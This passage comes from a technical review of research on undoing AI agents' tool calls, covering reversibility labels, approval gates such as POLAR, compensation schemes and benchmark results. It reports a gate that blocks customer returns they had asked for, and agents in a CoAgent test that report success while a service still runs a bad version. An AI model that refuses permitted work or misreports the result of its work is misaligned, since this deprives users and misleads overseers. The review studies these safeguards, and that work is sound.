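| R4 | 115 | 73 of 98 | 30 of 34 |
| Total | 536 | 363 of 481 | 75 of 148 |

When a hint and a label disagree, either could be wrong, so these figures are not accuracy rates. The registry's labels are drafts that its makers wrote with AI assistance, and the only reviewer, Sufi, was a coauthor. For 139 of his 148 ratings, an AI system proposed the class and he approved the proposals in batches. A planned comparison between three independent people didn't take place.

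The hints mostly match the registry for tools that only read and tools whose effects are permanent. In the three middle classes, where the possibility of an undo matters most, the hints matched 10 of 80 labels and the reviewer matched 17. The hints could never match R2 because they have no way to represent compensation.

Of the 31 tools in R1, the reviewer moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. Some disagreements came from different assumptions about who could perform the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change. The registry's rules exclude incidental notifications, such as the emails Jira sends when someone moves a due date, so a reviewer who counts them will choose a higher class even while agreeing on everything the tool does.

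If an agent asked for approval whenever the hints put a tool in R2 or above, it would fail to ask about 20 tools that require approval under the registry and would ask about 41 that don't. Developers had marked ten of those 20 as read-only, while the registry put them in R4.

Better labels don't necessarily reduce how often a system asks for approval. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 2,158 recorded test runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, against 1,895 for a simple rule that asks before every write. Their system would also have asked before the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular call, while the simple rule would have done so in 18. All 11 extra cases came from treating a web page request as a possible way to leak data, which has little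 to do with whether a call can be undone. Because the runs were recordings, they don't show how the agents would have behaved after a refusal.

### POLAR's search for a way back

*POLAR*, a preprint from October 2026, looks for a way back before each call and blocks the call if it can't find a good enough one. Someone who knows the field first describes every tool that changes data, using five relations:

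| Relation | What it means | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool reverses this one | w |
| Bounded reversibility | The call is reversible while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another tool offsets the effect at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| Irreversible consumption | The call uses something up for good | 0 |
| External side effect | The effect leaves the system | 0 |

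The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the author's confidence in the description. Suppose the author gives a booking's cancellation a weight of 0.9 and counts the cancellation fee as a loss of 0.1. The booking then scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81, above the cutoff of 0.80. If the author counted the fee as a loss of 0.2, the score would be 0.72 and the agent couldn't make the booking.

When the agent proposes several calls, the plan gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible call blocks the whole plan, even if the others are easy to undo. But this score doesn't account for the number of losses. A plan of ten bookings that each score 0.81 also scores 0.81, even if the customer would have to pay ten cancellation fees.

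The gate checks conditions against the current database but doesn't simulate the call or run the proposed inverse. An approved plan is only as reliable as the hand-written relations behind it. If the author lists a tool's inverse but forgets that the tool also sends an email, the gate may approve the call. Of the 979 plans approved in the tests, about a third depended on compensation, which offsets a call's effects rather than reversing them.

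The tests used τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. Its reward measures whether the agent completed the customer's task properly. With six models and three businesses there were 18 combinations, each with 150 attempted runs per method. The table gives the change in mean reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the gate was on:

| Business | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Nemotron-9B | Gemini Flash-Lite | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-27B |
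|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | +0.111 | +0.182 | +0.110 | +0.109 | −0.073 | −0.119 |
| Shop (retail) | −0.100 | +0.029 | −0.033 | −0.026 | −0.242 | −0.209 |
| Phone company (telecom) | +0.038 | +0.053 | −0.053 | 0.000 | +0.020 | −0.060 |

Reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. It fell for five of the six models in retail. The two models that did best without the gate lost reward in five of their six combinations. On the airline tasks, for example, Qwen3.5-27B's reward dropped from 0.660 to 0.541.

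The blocked calls suggest why performance suffered in retail. The gate blocked GPT-OSS-120B 150 times from returning delivered items and 103 times from exchanging them, because the relations list both as external side effects. But a customer who asks to return a pair of shoes wants that effect, and the gate measures only how hard a call is to reverse, not whether the customer asked for it.

The airline gains don't prove that the search for an inverse works. In one experiment, the gate had only the exact-inverse relation. No airline tool has an exact inverse, so the gate blocked almost every change, yet Qwen3-8B's reward still rose by 0.087. The reward rose by 0.080 when the gate also had the relations for bounded reversibility and compensation. The two results are too close to tell apart, so a weak agent may simply do better on this benchmark when something stops it from changing bookings.

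The reward also doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the share of justified blocks is unknown. The log records a refusal both when the gate blocks a dangerous call that the customer didn't need and when it blocks a legitimate return.

### From guessing the inverse to supplying it

Earlier systems, such as GoEx (Patil et al., 2024), asked a language model to propose the call that would reverse an API request. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas et al., 2025) mentions that GoEx also proposes dry runs for such requests. A model is well suited to matching "attach" with "detach" in an unfamiliar API, but it can't supply an old value it hasn't seen, so the system still has to read the data before overwriting it.

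According to *POLAR*, SagaLLM and STRATUS then extended recovery from single reverse calls to whole jobs. SagaLLM has a model write the compensating actions while it plans the job, and runs them in reverse order if a step fails. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud systems, keeps a stack of its actions and a checkpoint for each group of them. It decides whether to keep a group by measuring the fault's severity, and an "undo agent" reverses the groups it rejects.

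An agent system with a list of compensations still has to decide when to use them. The τ²-bench tests included a simplified version of SagaLLM's approach, which raised reward in 7 of the 18 combinations but lowered it for the stronger models on airline and retail tasks. That version didn't faithfully reproduce SagaLLM, so the result is only weak evidence about SagaLLM itself.

More recent designs put the responsibility on the tool. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets several agents work on the same system at once and requires every write to register its inverse before it runs. For example, the inverse of applying a new Kubernetes manifest, which describes an object, is to apply the manifest it replaced, so the old one must be saved first. CoAgent can then reverse the write without consulting a language model.

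CoAgent needs registered inverses because agents can make changes in the wrong order. In one test, a faulty update had left several services running a bad version. One agent set out to repair them while another made a trial copy of one of the services. The second agent read the bad version before the repair and copied it. The first agent had already listed the services it would repair, so it missed the copy. Both reported success, but the copy still ran the bad version. CoAgent sets an order for the agents in advance, notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and uses the inverses to move misplaced writes into the right order.

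The inverses depend on the kind of write. Lyu and colleagues call a write blind if its result doesn't depend on what was there before, as with overwriting a setting or deleting an entry. Undoing a blind write requires a copy of the old data. Other writes build on the existing state, for example by appending to a list or creating an entry whose id the server assigns. An inverse registered before a creation runs can't contain the new id, so the tool has to fill it in from the response.

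When a system offers only a command line, a component called ToolSmith writes new tools with inverses as the agents work. In a test on such a system, it built 25 tools, and the agents completed 63 of 71 tasks instead of 45, in 80% of the time. The tools were useful, but completing a task doesn't test their inverses unless something goes wrong along the way.

Gyawali and colleagues propose a shell that accepts plain-language requests and can undo a command's file changes without analyzing what the command does. The shell saves the old version of every file that a command changes, in what they call an inverse overlay, and copies the saved files back to undo the command. This works the same way for `rm`, `mv` or an unreadable script. The old versions take up disk space until the user gives up the option to undo.

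The overlay lets a user undo one command and keep later ones. If a later command has changed the same file, the shell could detect this from version numbers. A conflict would be harder to detect when a later package depends on an earlier one, since removing the earlier package breaks the later one even if no file has changed twice.

Restoring saved files can't undo requests to other services, so the shell blocks those requests unless the user allows them. For the longer term, Gyawali and colleagues suggest that each service's developers should write an undo routine, or "undo stub", for every operation. The response to the original call would include an "undo context" with the information needed to start the undo and any limits on it, such as a deadline. Gray similarly suggested in 1981 that the response to each booking should name the transaction that compensates for it.

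Undo contexts could also pass through a chain of services. Suppose a travel service books a hotel that allows cancellation for 48 hours and a flight that allows it for 24. The travel service would combine the two and return a 24-hour deadline for undoing the whole trip. An agent that saved the response would then have the undo instructions and the deadline, which aren't in the arguments. The proposal depends on developers writing an undo routine for every operation, and some operations will have none.

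### Labels set in advance

*Revisable by Design* shows what an agent can do once it has reliable labels. It sorts actions into four classes:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Read a file |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Create a file, then delete it |
| Compensable | Another action makes the result acceptable | Book a ticket, then cancel for a fee |
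| Irreversible | No affordable compensation exists | Delete the only copy of some data |

"Idempotent" is narrower here than in the Model Context Protocol's hints, where it also covers overwrites. Reusing a label from those hints here could therefore mark an overwrite as harmless.

When the user changes the instructions during a task, the agent looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new ones. It keeps everything before that action, compensates for what it can and replans the rest. If the user switches a party from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent has sent a proposal, the agent can keep its research and send a correction.

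This approach discarded 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again from the beginning, in a test of 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 across all the methods compared. Result quality was about the same, at 3.07 and 3.17 respectively on a scale from 1 to 5. But the tools were simulated and already labeled with the correct class. A real agent might have a "create file" tool that silently overwrites an existing file, and trusting its "reversible" label would lose the old contents.

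*Task-State Governance* tested recovery in a benchmark that scored each trial against a hidden specification of the correct result, not the agent's own report. Its system, which classifies actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, restored the protected data in 4 of the 6 trials that required it. The two comparison agents had no restore function and failed every such trial (3 for one agent, 5 for the other). Six trials are too few to estimate a success rate, and the results don't show whether the system's two failures came from misclassifying the action or from the recovery step.

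### Can language models make the judgement themselves?

These results don't measure how accurately a language model can decide on its own whether a call can be undone. The classifier in *Can You Undo It?* follows written rules, and the POLAR gate makes no model calls when it decides. The agent in *Revisable by Design* asks a model whether an earlier action conflicts with the new instructions, but it gets the action's class from the label.

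Lyu and colleagues report that a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was wrong in 5% of trials when deciding whether another agent's change affected its own plan. This is a different task from judging whether a call can be undone. A model could do it well and still not notice that a PUT request erases the fields it leaves out.

The τ²-bench tests included a language-model critic, adapted from InferAct, that checks whether a proposed action fits the user's intent. It raised reward in 9 of the 18 combinations, against POLAR's 8. It did worse than POLAR on airline tasks with all six models but better on retail tasks with five of them, perhaps because it could detect that the customer had asked for the return. This comparison again measures task completion, not how well the critic judges which actions can be undone.

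The closest evidence is the review of the registry, where an AI system proposed most of the ratings. At least one proposal was clearly wrong. The system put the browser tool browser_find in R0, the rating for tools that change nothing, but the tool can write its results to disk. It does so only if the call includes an optional file name, in which case it creates a file or may overwrite an existing one.

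A direct test would have to run the proposed inverses as well as collect the labels, and do so from more than one starting state. If the stock is always 12 before the agent sets it to 20, a model that answers "set it back to 12" passes every time, even if it only guessed the old value. A model that guessed would fail when the test was repeated with a starting stock of 17 and the same log.
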